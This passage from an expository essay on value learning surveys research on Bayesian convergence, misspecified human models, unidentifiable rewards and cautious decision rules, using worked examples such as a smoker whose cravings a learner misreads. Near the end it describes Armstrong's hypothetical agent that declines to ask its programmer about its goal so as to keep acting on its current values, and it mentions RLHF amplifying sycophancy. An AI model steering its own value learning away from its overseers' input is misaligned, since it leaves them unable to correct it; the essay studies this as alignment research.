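The second condition is stricter than it looks, because two distributions can be almost identical and still have an infinite KL divergence if one rules out a rare outcome that the other allows. In 1963 the statistician David Freedman constructed a prior for a die with infinitely many sides. It gave positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true distribution, in the ordinary sense of closeness, but the posterior converged on a different distribution.

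Bayesians objected that nobody would use a prior like Freedman's. Diaconis and Freedman (1986) replied in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* with a standard problem, estimating the centre of a set of noisy measurements, and a kind of prior that working statisticians had proposed. For some noise whose distribution has three peaks, the estimate ends up near one of two wrong values, with about an even chance of each. The average or the median of the measurements would have found the centre. Freedman also proved that, in a technical sense, convergence fails for most combinations of a truth and a prior. Kleijn takes this to show that convergence needs a condition on the prior, which Schwartz had already supplied, not that Bayesian methods should be rejected.

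These failures need an infinite number of possible outcomes. When there are finitely many, as with Ana's tea and coffee, a prior that doesn't exclude the truth is enough. A value learner therefore has less to fear from Freedman's examples than from a hypothesis space that leaves the truth out. Put together, its conditions for converging on the right values are these:

- Some hypothesis contains the principals' true values and has a positive prior. On a continuum, there must be enough prior probability on hypotheses that predict almost exactly as well.
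- The same hypothesis contains the right model of people. True values joined to a wrong model make a false hypothesis.
- Different values would lead to different data.
- The values stay fixed, and the observations are independent, or depend on each other in ways that the model describes.
- The learner's approximation stays close to the exact posterior.

Theorems tend to guarantee less when observations are dependent. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) consider the most probable hypotheses that together make up any fixed share of the posterior. They prove that if the truth has a positive prior, all of these hypotheses eventually make almost the same predictions as the truth about what the learner will actually see. Two of them could still give different predictions about what would happen if the learner did something new, just as Ana's two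 possible reasons for drinking tea give different predictions about decaffeinated coffee.

### When every hypothesis is wrong

A learner whose hypotheses are all false still updates, and it usually still becomes confident. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on a limited set of hypotheses, which may contain more than one. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) showed that, under general conditions, these are the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. The learner therefore ends up with the hypotheses that predict the data best, whether or not they get the values right.

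Berk also found that the posterior need not settle if several hypotheses tie for the best fit. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads 40% of the time or 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The natural logarithm of the odds moves up or down at random in steps of about 0.4, and after 10,000 tosses it is typically about 40 away from zero. Most of the time the learner is almost certain of one of the two wrong answers, and eventually it will become almost certain of the other.

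### A smoker who wants to quit

Tom wants to quit smoking but smokes on 70% of the occasions when he could. A learner assumes that he is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and considers two hypotheses about what he values.

| Hypothesis | Predicted rate of smoking | KL divergence from Tom's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Values smoking by one unit | 73% | 0.002 |
| Values not smoking by one unit | 27% | 0.402 |

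Each time Tom smokes, the log-odds in favour of "values smoking" rise by 1, and each time he refrains they fall by 1. The average change per occasion is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is also the difference between the two divergences. After 100 occasions the log-odds are about 40, so the odds are about e⁴⁰, or more than 200 quadrillion to 1. Luck could move the log-odds up or down by 10 or so, but the learner will still buy Tom cigarettes.

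The losing hypothesis described Tom's values correctly. It lost because the learner's model of people leaves out craving, so the learner can explain his frequent smoking only by assuming that he likes the result. No designer would deliberately make the other learner's mistake of assuming that Ana picks the worse drink, but Tom's learner uses the standard model of people.

Better evidence may not be enough to correct the learner. Suppose Tom buys nicotine patches one week, and the learner's model gives this a 30% chance if he values not smoking and a 1% chance if he values smoking. The purchase adds 3.4 to the log-odds in favour of the right answer. But if Tom has a dozen occasions to smoke each day, his smoking that week adds about 34 in favour of the wrong one, because the model misinterprets his smoking and he smokes far more often than he buys patches.

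### How much damage a small error does

Tom's learner had a very inaccurate model, which predicted that someone with his values would smoke 27% of the time. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines whether a slightly inaccurate model leads to only slightly inaccurate inferred values. It presents a discouraging theorem, an encouraging one, and experiments that support the encouraging one.

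The discouraging theorem concerns actions that vary continuously, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any model of people, any set of recorded actions and any margin of error, Hong and colleagues construct a person whose behaviour stays within that margin of the model in every situation. Yet the learner's estimate of this person's reward function is badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible error. They do this by changing the person's behaviour at exactly the recorded actions. In one example, the person behaves just as the model predicts, except that for certain values they are a billion times more drawn to a tiny interval around the one action the learner sees.

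Real people are unlikely to be so perverse. For the encouraging theorem, Hong and colleagues assume that the logarithm of the probability of each action is a smoothly curved, single-peaked function of the reward parameters, with a curvature of at least c. Roughly, if making chocolate more rewarding has already put someone off vanilla, making it more rewarding still can't bring them back. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence between person and model

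so halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the values. The divergence in this formula compares the person with what the model predicts for someone who has the person's true values. For Tom it is 0.402, so the formula allows a large error, and a large error is what the learner makes.

In the experiments, simulated people crossed small grids containing lava or landed a spacecraft in the video game Lunar Lander. Some overestimated their control over events, some were short-sighted, and some were still learning the game. In each case, the error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as the error in the learner's model of the person shrank. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real players of Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. They trained a program to imitate these players, then moved the learner's model step by step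 from near-perfect play toward the imitation. The inferred reward improved with no sudden failures. But this was an easy test, because the learner only had to infer the position of the landing pad, and the players weren't doing something they wished they could stop.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It examines which mistakes about people leave the inferred values good enough to act on. A learner that assumes people choose perfectly can't tolerate any mistake. The Boltzmann model tolerates some. If the aim is only to find the best course of action, it works for anyone who chooses the best action more often than any other, whatever the exact probabilities. Tom doesn't meet this condition. If the aim is to rank every possible course of action correctly, the only mistake the model tolerates is a wrong value of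 β.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures how wrong the inferred values can be when the learner's model of behaviour is wrong. For any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with values, including the Boltzmann model, an arbitrarily small departure from the model can produce an error close to the maximum. Suppose Ana very slightly prefers coffee, and the Boltzmann model predicts that she chooses tea 49.5% of the time. But the tea is closer, so she chooses it 50.5% of the time. The model is wrong by one percentage point, and the learner concludes that she prefers tea.

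This example also shows why the two groups disagree. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between reward functions, and here the inferred preference is only 0.04 of a unit from the true one. Skalse and Abate compare only how reward functions rank courses of action, and the learner has the ranking backwards. They point out that two reward functions with opposite rankings can be arbitrarily close by Hong and colleagues' measure. But reversing a preference that Ana barely has would do her almost no harm at breakfast. The harm would be greater if an AI added up faint preferences like hers over billions of people to make a major decision.

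Skalse and Abate found the same sensitivity to a wrong discount rate, which describes how much less people value later rewards. If someone values a reward tomorrow at 90% of the same reward today, giving up 90 now for 100 tomorrow is worth nothing to them. A learner that assumes 91% would value the same exchange at 1. A reward function may contain exchanges like this so large that the false gain outweighs everything else the person cares about. Estimates of real discount rates vary widely, so no learner can expect to have the rate exactly right. But these are worst cases, and Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance could remove them, as long as the true one is not ruled out.

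In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), the error in the learned reward comes partly from limited data and partly from the learner's mistakes about how the world works. Collecting more preferences reduces only the first part. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still finding out what is good for them. Knowing that someone's choices will become nearly optimal is generally not enough to recover all their preferences, because those choices may not reveal how they rank the options they avoid. Assuming Boltzmann rationality restores a guarantee, but someone who is still learning isn't perfectly Boltzmann-rational, because that requires knowing the value of every action.

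### Misjudged options, biases and goals

Much of the damage in practice may come from ordinary misunderstandings. Suppose a shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes they saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The example comes from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020), which studies what happens when a learner is wrong about which options a person had.

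They simulated people demonstrating routes past lava in four grids of 20 by 20 squares, and gave the robot five kinds of wrong belief about which routes each person had considered. The median loss was zero for every kind, because the robot's beliefs usually did not shift enough to change what it did. The effects of crediting people with too many options and too few cancelled out on average, as long as the best route was among both the options people considered and those the robot thought they had considered.

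The worst results came when the robot and the person each had options that the other lacked and only the robot knew of the best one. The robot's losses could then be ten times the largest in the neighbouring categories. In the extreme case, the person's choice was the worst of all the options the robot considered, and the robot's beliefs moved strongly toward the opposite of the person's values. A small difference in options can cause this kind of error. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, since "goal" suggests an ending, but the robot thought the person had also considered stopping elsewhere. The person's best remaining route crossed some lava, and the robot badly misjudged what the person cared about.

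In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with eight kinds of departure from perfect rationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and the illusion of control. They used 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. The learner computed the exact Bayesian posterior, so any failure came from its model. When it treated these people as Boltzmann-rational, it sometimes gave the true reward function a lower probability after seeing their behaviour than before.

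But when the learner had the right model of a bias, seven of the eight kinds of bias, at some strength, revealed more about the reward function than perfect rationality did. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences, far-sighted drivers merged in much the same way whatever they wanted, so the learner gained almost nothing from watching them (0.004 units of information, out of a possible 1.39). Short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed swerved off the road to overtake, and the learner gained 0.70 units, enough to cut four possibilities to two. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. This is good evidence that work on psychology would help value learning, although the people were all simulated and each had a single, well-defined bias.

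Another mistake is to confuse what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may love vegetables, or may hate them and want to be healthy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a three-state model to show how bad the results of this mistake can be. In a version with a runner, an ordinary day is worth 0, a day of gruelling training −1, and the race that follows it 100. Chances to train for a race come up about once in 100 days. Taking every chance gives the runner an average of (100 − 1) / 102, or about 0.97 a day.

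Suppose a learner sees the runner choose to train and gives training a small value of its own, say 5. The learner then values racing whenever possible at (100 + 5) / 102, or about 1.03 a day, and training every day without ever racing at 5 a day. An AI acting on these values would keep the runner in training forever, which is actually worth −1 a day, the lowest possible value. Marklund and colleagues prove that in their model even a slight confusion of means with ends leads to this result if the final reward is large enough and the chances to reach it are rare enough.

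They also prove that a common method of reward learning produces the confusion by itself. The method assumes that people compare two short sequences of events by the rewards in them. If people also consider where each sequence leads, a learner given unlimited comparisons of single steps would mistake each state's long-term value for its immediate reward. It would still predict those comparisons perfectly. Marklund and colleagues have proved the disaster only for one small example, but they expect it wherever something very good is hard to repeat and a step toward it is easy to repeat.

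People's judgements may also fail to fit any set of values the learner can represent. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) includes an example from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots on people's comparisons of answers. The learner gives each answer a score and assumes people make Boltzmann choices between them. In the example, there are four answers, a, b, c and d, and people prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time, and c to b 64% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce, so the learner can only fit them approximately. People's choices favour the pair a and b on average, but the best-fitting scores favour c and d.

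### Inventing better hypotheses

If Dearnaley is right that a capable learner looks for missing hypotheses, Tom's learner might come up with a third, that Tom wants to quit but cravings make him smoke 70% of the time.

The new hypothesis would do surprisingly well. The odds of e⁴⁰ were only against one bad rival, "values not smoking". The 100 occasions that counted so heavily against that rival provide almost no evidence about whether Tom likes smoking or craves it, because the two predictions, 70% and 73%, are nearly the same. On average, those occasions favour craving by 1.27 to 1. The learner would lose its certainty as soon as it took the new hypothesis seriously, and what it believed next would depend on its prior and on other evidence, such as the patches.

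It is less clear what would lead the learner to investigate. Over 100 occasions, it predicted that Tom would smoke about 73 times and he smoked 70, a difference well within chance. The gap would take about 800 occasions to reach two standard deviations, a common threshold for suspicion. Even then, the easiest fix would be to let the strength of the preference vary. The learner would then conclude that Tom prefers smoking by 0.85 of a unit instead of 1, match his smoking rate exactly, and have no further reason to investigate. Some wrong models are easier to detect. Freedman and colleagues point out that when a person picks an option that the robot's model treated as unavailable, the robot can detect the error and should fall back on some safe behaviour.

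People have written a great deal about wanting to quit smoking, so a prior from a language model, as Dearnaley proposes, would include craving from the start. It would also include myopia, overconfidence and the other biases that Chan and colleagues tested, since psychologists have already named them. This is a strong reply to the smoker example but a weaker one to the general problem. Skalse and Abate think that nobody will ever have a completely correct model of human behaviour, and their results leave open the possibility that a small remaining error could do great harm. Hong and colleagues expect gradual improvement instead. If they are right, an AI that did good work in psychology would get steadily closer to people's values, but it would correct only the errors that lead it to make wrong predictions or that somebody has described.

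### Acting cautiously

A learner may be able to avoid disaster without finding the truth if it judges plans by the worst case, much as Dearnaley's cautious chemist does, and the truth is among the hypotheses it takes seriously. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a committee of wise people who hold different theories, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. The member with the correct theory may be outvoted if the committee votes on whether a plan is dangerous. But if the committee adopts the highest estimate of danger from any member, that estimate can't be too low.

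Bengio and colleagues weight theories by plausibility. They multiply each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts, then use the probability of harm predicted by the theory with the highest product. Suppose Tom's learner gave the craving theory a prior of 5% and "values smoking" the other 95%. After 100 occasions, it would give the craving theory about 6%. The learner is deciding whether to buy him a carton of cigarettes.

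| Theory | Posterior | Probability that the carton harms Tom | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values smoking | 94% | 2% | 0.019 |
| Wants to quit but has cravings | 6% | 90% | 0.054 |

Averaging over the theories gives a probability of harm of about 7%, a risk the learner might accept. The cautious rule uses the second theory's estimate of 90%, so the learner rightly doesn't buy the carton, even though it still thinks Tom probably likes smoking.

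Bengio and colleagues prove that if the true theory has a positive prior and the observations are independent, the cautious estimate is eventually at least as high as the true probability of harm. The theorem doesn't bound how many observations this takes. For dependent observations, they derive bounds that hold only with a certain probability. Their method needs data about what counts as harm, and they leave how to get it to future work. If the learner has to infer harm from people's reactions, what it infers again depends on its model of people.

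Cohen and Hutter apply the same idea to an agent that plans. The agent takes the most probable models of the world until they cover a set share of its posterior, say 95%, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across them. At random times, it can also hand a decision to a mentor, who may be a human, but only when the mentor looks likely to do better than the agent's own worst-case estimate. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. They also show that designers can make the agent cautious enough that it will probably never cause a kind of event that hasn't happened before, even one the designers couldn't have described in advance.

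The designers have to choose the share. The agent would ignore Tom's craving at 90% but take it into account at 95%, because "values smoking" covers only 94%. Raising the share also brings in stranger models, some of which will predict disaster from almost any plan. Cohen and Hutter mention 2003 experiments by Chris Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their exact agent would also need an infeasible amount of computation, and it receives its rewards directly instead of inferring what people want.

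Caution doesn't help the learner that has only the first two hypotheses. One of them has Tom's values right and counts against the carton, but its posterior is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The cautious rule weights it by that number, so it has almost no effect on the decision. An agent like Cohen and Hutter's would take that hypothesis into account only if the set the agent considered covered all but a few quintillionths of its posterior. The learner could instead treat its evidence as weaker than it seems. If it divided every change in the log-odds by 100, the odds in favour of "values smoking" would be only 1.5 to 1 after Tom's first 100 occasions, but they would be back at e⁴⁰ to 1 after 10,000.

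Both proofs assume that the true hypothesis is in the hypothesis space, as Doob's and Schwartz's do. Cohen and Hutter can call this assumption harmless for an ideal agent that considers every computable model of the world. A real agent can consider only a limited set of models, and for a value learner that set must include a hypothesis with the right values and a good enough account of why people so often act against them. The mentor can't make up for the lack of such a hypothesis, because the probability that the agent consults the mentor falls toward zero as the agent learns.

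## Whether human behaviour is enough to reveal human values

A learner can fail to find the correct values even if they are in its hypothesis space. Two sets of values that predict the same behaviour are unidentifiable from it, because observing more of that behaviour doesn't change the odds between them. Whichever set was more probable under the prior remains more probable.

The problem has existed since the methods were first developed. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* worked out every reward function under which a given way of behaving is optimal. One of these fits any behaviour because it gives every outcome a value of zero, which, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, makes everything a person could do equally good. The original paper's solution was to choose the reward function under which the person's actual behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest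 margin. This gives a definite answer, but one that depends as much on the designers' choice of rule as on the data.

Random mistakes make the problem easier. A Boltzmann-rational person who valued nothing would choose at random. Ana's 15 teas out of 20 are about 13 times as probable if she prefers tea by one unit as they are if she values nothing, so they count against the reward of zero. Her five coffees are also useful, because if she had never chosen coffee, the learner could put no upper limit on how much she preferred tea.

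### What different situations reveal

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates two kinds of ambiguity about what someone's rewards are. One is superficial, because doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each doesn't change which behaviour is best. The other comes from watching the person in too few situations.

Ben walks to a café every morning. He values a reward that comes one step later at 90% of an immediate one, and staying at home is worth 0 to him. He may dislike the walk (−1) and love the coffee (10), or he may love the walk (8) and not care about the coffee (0). Going out is worth the same either way:

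−1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8

8 + 0.9 × 0 = 8

Both hypotheses therefore predict that he will go equally often.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that this kind of ambiguity is always present when a learner watches one person in one environment. They assume someone who acts optimally except for a liking for varied choices, which produces noisy behaviour much like Boltzmann rationality. If π(a | s) is how often the person takes action a in situation s, λ is the amount of noise and γ is the discount rate (0.9 for Ben), then the rewards that fit are

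reward(s, a) = λ × log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the situations that a leads to)

Here v gives each situation a long-term value, and any choice of v fits the behaviour equally well. For example, with 10 situations and four actions in each, the learner must find 40 rewards. The frequencies of the four actions in each situation must add up to 1, so they supply only 30 independent numbers, which leaves the 10 values in v free.

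Watching Ben when the café is closed would settle the question. If he dislikes the walk he will usually stay at home, and if he loves it he will usually go anyway. Watching him when he is less patient would also help, because at a discount rate of 50% going out is worth 4 if he dislikes the walk and still 8 if he loves it. Cao and colleagues showed that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments, or at two discount rates, is generally enough to determine every reward up to a constant. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability* considers a learner that can choose which environments to watch someone in, and the number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact test of whether data from several people are enough.

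These results are encouraging, but they assume that the same reward function produced all the data. Two people who differ in patience are unlikely to have the same values in every other respect. The results also assume a fixed discount rate, as *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but when the 30 days are up, some of them take the $100 rather than wait another day, a reversal that no fixed rate produces.

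### When ambiguity does harm

An AI that only has to get Ben out of the door on time doesn't need to know why he goes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) formalised this idea in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They called data sufficient for a task if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in that task. They found that most kinds of data are sufficient for finding the best course of action, as long as the environment stays the same.

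A powerful AI would change the environment. Bringing coffee to Ben's bed would please him if he dislikes the walk and spoil his morning if he loves it. Skalse and colleagues also proved a more worrying result about actions with uncertain outcomes. Ben sometimes takes a bus that follows the coast half the time and goes through a tunnel the other half. His choices show only that a ride is worth 5 to him on average. The coast could be worth 10 and the tunnel 0, or the coast 0 and the tunnel 10, or the coast 1,000 and the tunnel −990. If an AI changed the timetable so that 90% of buses followed the coast, a ride would be worth 9, 1 or 801 respectively. Ben's earlier behaviour puts no limit on what a ride could be worth once the chances change. The theorem assumes that rewards depend on the outcome of an action as well as the action itself, which seems right for bus rides.

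The learner could ask Ben whether he prefers the coast. If people make Boltzmann choices when they compare short sequences of events, unlimited comparisons reveal the reward of everything that can happen. Mistakes are again informative, because their frequency shows how strong each preference is. Suppose Ben picks the coast over the tunnel 99% of the time, but picks the tunnel over walking only 55% of the time. The first preference is then worth 4.6 units and the second only 0.2, so he should give up a guaranteed tunnel ride for an even chance of the coast or a walk. The learner could not have inferred this if Ben's choices had been perfectly consistent, because they would have revealed only the order of his preferences. But the inference depends on the exact form of the noise in his choices.

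Even when people are asked directly which of two things they prefer, a learner needs a model of how they answer to infer their values. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding toward the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The usual model assumes that people prefer the clip with more reward, which is the first, because only the second includes any damage. Knox and colleagues suggest that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible driving. They proved that if people do judge this way, unlimited comparisons identify a reward function with the same best courses of action as the true one, while the usual model lacks this guarantee in several circumstances. They also found that their model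 predicted real people's comparisons better in a simple grid world.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proved that people who are still discovering their own tastes may never reveal all of them. A viewer who always picks thrillers may care for nothing else, or may like every genre equally. Copying the viewer's latest choice still works well, because with rewards between 0 and 1, the copier's total loss exceeds the viewer's by at most 1.

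If the viewer's choices become Boltzmann-rational with experience, the learner can infer the reward of each genre from how often the viewer chooses it. When the viewer learns fast enough, observing the viewer for four times as long roughly halves the average error. But this guarantee weakens as the least popular option is chosen less often. An AI would be slow to learn how bad people find the things they almost never choose, such as disasters.

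### Values and mistakes together

All these results assume that the learner knows how values produce behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what happens when the learner must infer this too. They call the process that turns values into behaviour a planner. Even if the learner knows what a person would do in every possible situation, it still has to work out which planner and reward function produced that behaviour. At least four pairs of planner and reward function fit the behaviour of Tom, who smokes on 70% of occasions.

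| What Tom values | How he chooses | Predicted rate of smoking | What an AI serving those values would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking, by 0.85 of a unit | Usually picks what he values more | 70% | Buy him cigarettes |
| Not smoking, by 0.85 of a unit | Usually picks what he values less | 70% | Help him quit |
| Nothing | Follows habit, whatever he values | 70% | Nothing in particular |
| Not smoking | Cravings often overrule him | 70% | Help him quit |

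The second pair gives the right answer about cigarettes by accident. Tom also eats when he is hungry and avoids touching a hot stove, so an AI that applied the same planner to the rest of his life would conclude that he wants to starve and to burn himself.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that every reward function is compatible with all behaviour, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and does what the person does. Observing more situations, which helped in Ben's example, can't rule out such a planner, because it can also match what he does when the café is closed. Without further assumptions, whatever the AI does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

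The gap appears in Bayes's rule itself. The likelihood of some behaviour, given a reward function R, is

P(behaviour | R) = Σ over planners p of P(behaviour | R, p) × P(p)

If the learner has no prior over planners, it has no likelihood, and it can't start updating.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often face several theories that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. A learner could do the same by giving shorter programs a higher prior, as Solomonoff induction does. If each extra bit halves the prior, a pair that is 30 bits longer than its rival starts at odds of a billion to one against, and if both predict the same behaviour it stays there. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this would favour the wrong pairs:

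1. Running a planner on a reward function produces the behaviour. The shortest program for the behaviour alone is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest pair.
2. A few more lines turn a program for the behaviour into a pair. The planner can ignore rewards, with every reward set to zero. Or the reward can be 1 for doing whatever the person does, with a planner that simply maximises it. Putting a minus sign on both the reward and the planner gives a third pair.
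3. These three pairs are therefore almost as short as any pair that fits.
4. A pair that matches human judgement must also specify which actions are mistakes, and how large the mistakes are, so it is much longer.

The first three steps hold in any programming language that can express the basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann call the last step a conjecture. Part of their evidence comes from anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects what people will pay. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed their offers for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human values would have to include how much of each offer was a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to separate preferences from errors and have not found one.

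This evidence shows that the right pair is long, but not that anything shorter would produce the same behaviour. If a brain contains goals, methods of planning and particular sources of error, the shortest program that reproduces its behaviour in every situation may have to contain them too. The three artificial pairs would then be slightly longer than the right one, because they include that program and a few extra lines. A similar trick is possible in physics, where a "law" could just list everything that happens, yet physicists still do well by preferring simple laws. But physicists mostly need predictions, while a value learner has to separate goals from errors. The shortest program for a brain might have dozens of parts, with nothing to mark which of them an AI should serve.

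Even if the correct pair of reward and planner is the shortest, the pair with both negated is only a few bits longer. If negating them adds ten bits, a prior that favours shorter programs makes the correct pair about 1,000 times as probable. In a programming language whose basic operation is to minimise, the negated pair could have that advantage instead. Designers who chose a language in which "maximise" is shorter would be making a small assumption about people.

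Armstrong and Mindermann also considered penalising slow programs, but this does not solve the problem. Another option they considered was requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which excludes the three artificial pairs but not mixtures of them. For example, the planner could ignore rewards in half of all situations and maximise an artificial reward in the rest.

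Looking inside the person's head might help more. In their example, Alice holds a strong poker hand against Bob, who is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want the opposite, to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. A programmer who could read her thoughts as code could see whether she was using the cards or Bob's behaviour, but would first have to know which parts of the code represented each.

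### Learning people's biases

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a neural network can learn the planner from data with some help. In its example, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A learner that attributed this to a weakness for immediate pleasures might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night. It might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

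The experiment used 12 kinds of simulated agent in small grids with a few good and bad squares. Some agents were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted, and half of them also made random errors. After 8,000 demonstrations, Shah and colleagues measured how much of the possible reward a perfect planner would collect if it used the rewards the network had inferred.

| What the learner assumed | Average share of the possible reward |
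|---|---|
| Agents plan perfectly | 67% |
| Agents are Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| Unknown biases, with known goals in 7,000 of the demonstrations | 90% |
| Unknown biases, but planning is close to perfect | 86% |
| Unknown biases, and nothing about how good the planning is | 3% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but only when the learner started with an assumption. The learner in the fourth row got that assumption from training on perfect planners before it saw the real agents. The learner in the last row lacked this training and failed, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

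When the agent was perfectly rational and the walls of the grid moved, that learner predicted 72% of the agent's moves, compared with 64% for the learner that began with near-perfect planning. Yet the rewards it inferred were worth 2.6% of the maximum, compared with 88.5% for the other learner. This casts doubt on the hope that a learner will correct its account of human values by doing better science, because the learner that predicted more accurately inferred worse values.

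The experiment was limited because its simulated agents had the same bias in every grid, while people may plan differently in different parts of their lives. The neural network was also a poor substitute for an exact planner. When the agent was perfectly rational, replacing the network with an exact model of the agent's planning raised the score from about 87% to 98%. Shah and colleagues thought this loss from using a network outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, though they expected better networks to reduce the loss.

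### Where the assumptions come from

People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone, because the theorem applies to people too. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

People also say when they have made a mistake. If Tom tells his friends that he wishes he could stop smoking, a learner that takes him at his word has strong evidence that he doesn't value smoking. But speech is also behaviour, and the learner needs an assumption to interpret it. Suppose Ana says that she prefers tea to coffee. A learner convinced that she always acts against her own interests would conclude that she prefers coffee and asked for tea because she likes it less.

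Taking people at their word is also risky because what they say when asked may not match what they do. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with language models instructed to value particular things. The preferences the models showed in standard tests did not consistently explain their choices in strategic games. People might be more consistent, but a learner could not assume that.

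Language models can acquire normative assumptions without anyone specifying them explicitly. Human writing is full of regret, excuses and advice, so a model that learns to predict it also learns what people would call a mistake. Dearnaley's proposed prior would contain much of this information. That answers much of Armstrong and Mindermann's challenge, because the people who wrote the text already had the assumptions that behaviour alone does not reveal.

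The resulting judgements could still be biased. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) cites the working paper *Large language models assume people are more rational than we really are*. A learner that made this assumption would be too quick to conclude that Tom smokes because he likes it. More evidence could correct the bias, since how often people act against their stated plans is a question of fact.

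Updating can also tell the AI whether people would call an action a mistake, because that is a question of fact. But the designers have to supply the rule that the AI should treat an action as a mistake if people would call it one, just as the AI in Bostrom's thought experiment has to start out with the goal of realising whatever the paper in the envelope describes. The rule might be short: people mostly choose what serves them, mostly mean what they say, and are usually right about which of their actions were slips. If the prior favoured this rule over its complete reversal by 999 to 1, and both predicted the same behaviour, the odds would stay at 999 to 1 however much behaviour the AI observed. The AI would keep a wrong rule in the same way, however good it was at research.

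Even a good rule leaves some questions open, because people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other side. A learner could predict all of these judgements perfectly and still need a way to choose between them. For example, Tom might think his evening cigarette is a harmless pleasure while his doctor calls it an addiction.

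## Whether values hold still and feedback stays independent

The convergence theorems apply to an observer who watches people without affecting them. A deployed value learner would talk to its principals, do things for them and ask for feedback, so its actions would help produce its evidence. Over time, those actions could also change what its principals want.

### Steering the answer

An agent that learns values on the job already has some values, and these can affect what it is willing to learn. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, illustrates this with an agent that gives a 50% probability to each of two goals, baking cakes and causing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmer about its goal first. If it acts without asking, it causes three deaths, for an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, but judges what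 it will do afterwards by its present, undecided values, the expected score is

0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1

so it doesn't ask. Armstrong's first repair is to make the agent judge each future action by the values it will hold at that time. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and the agent asks.

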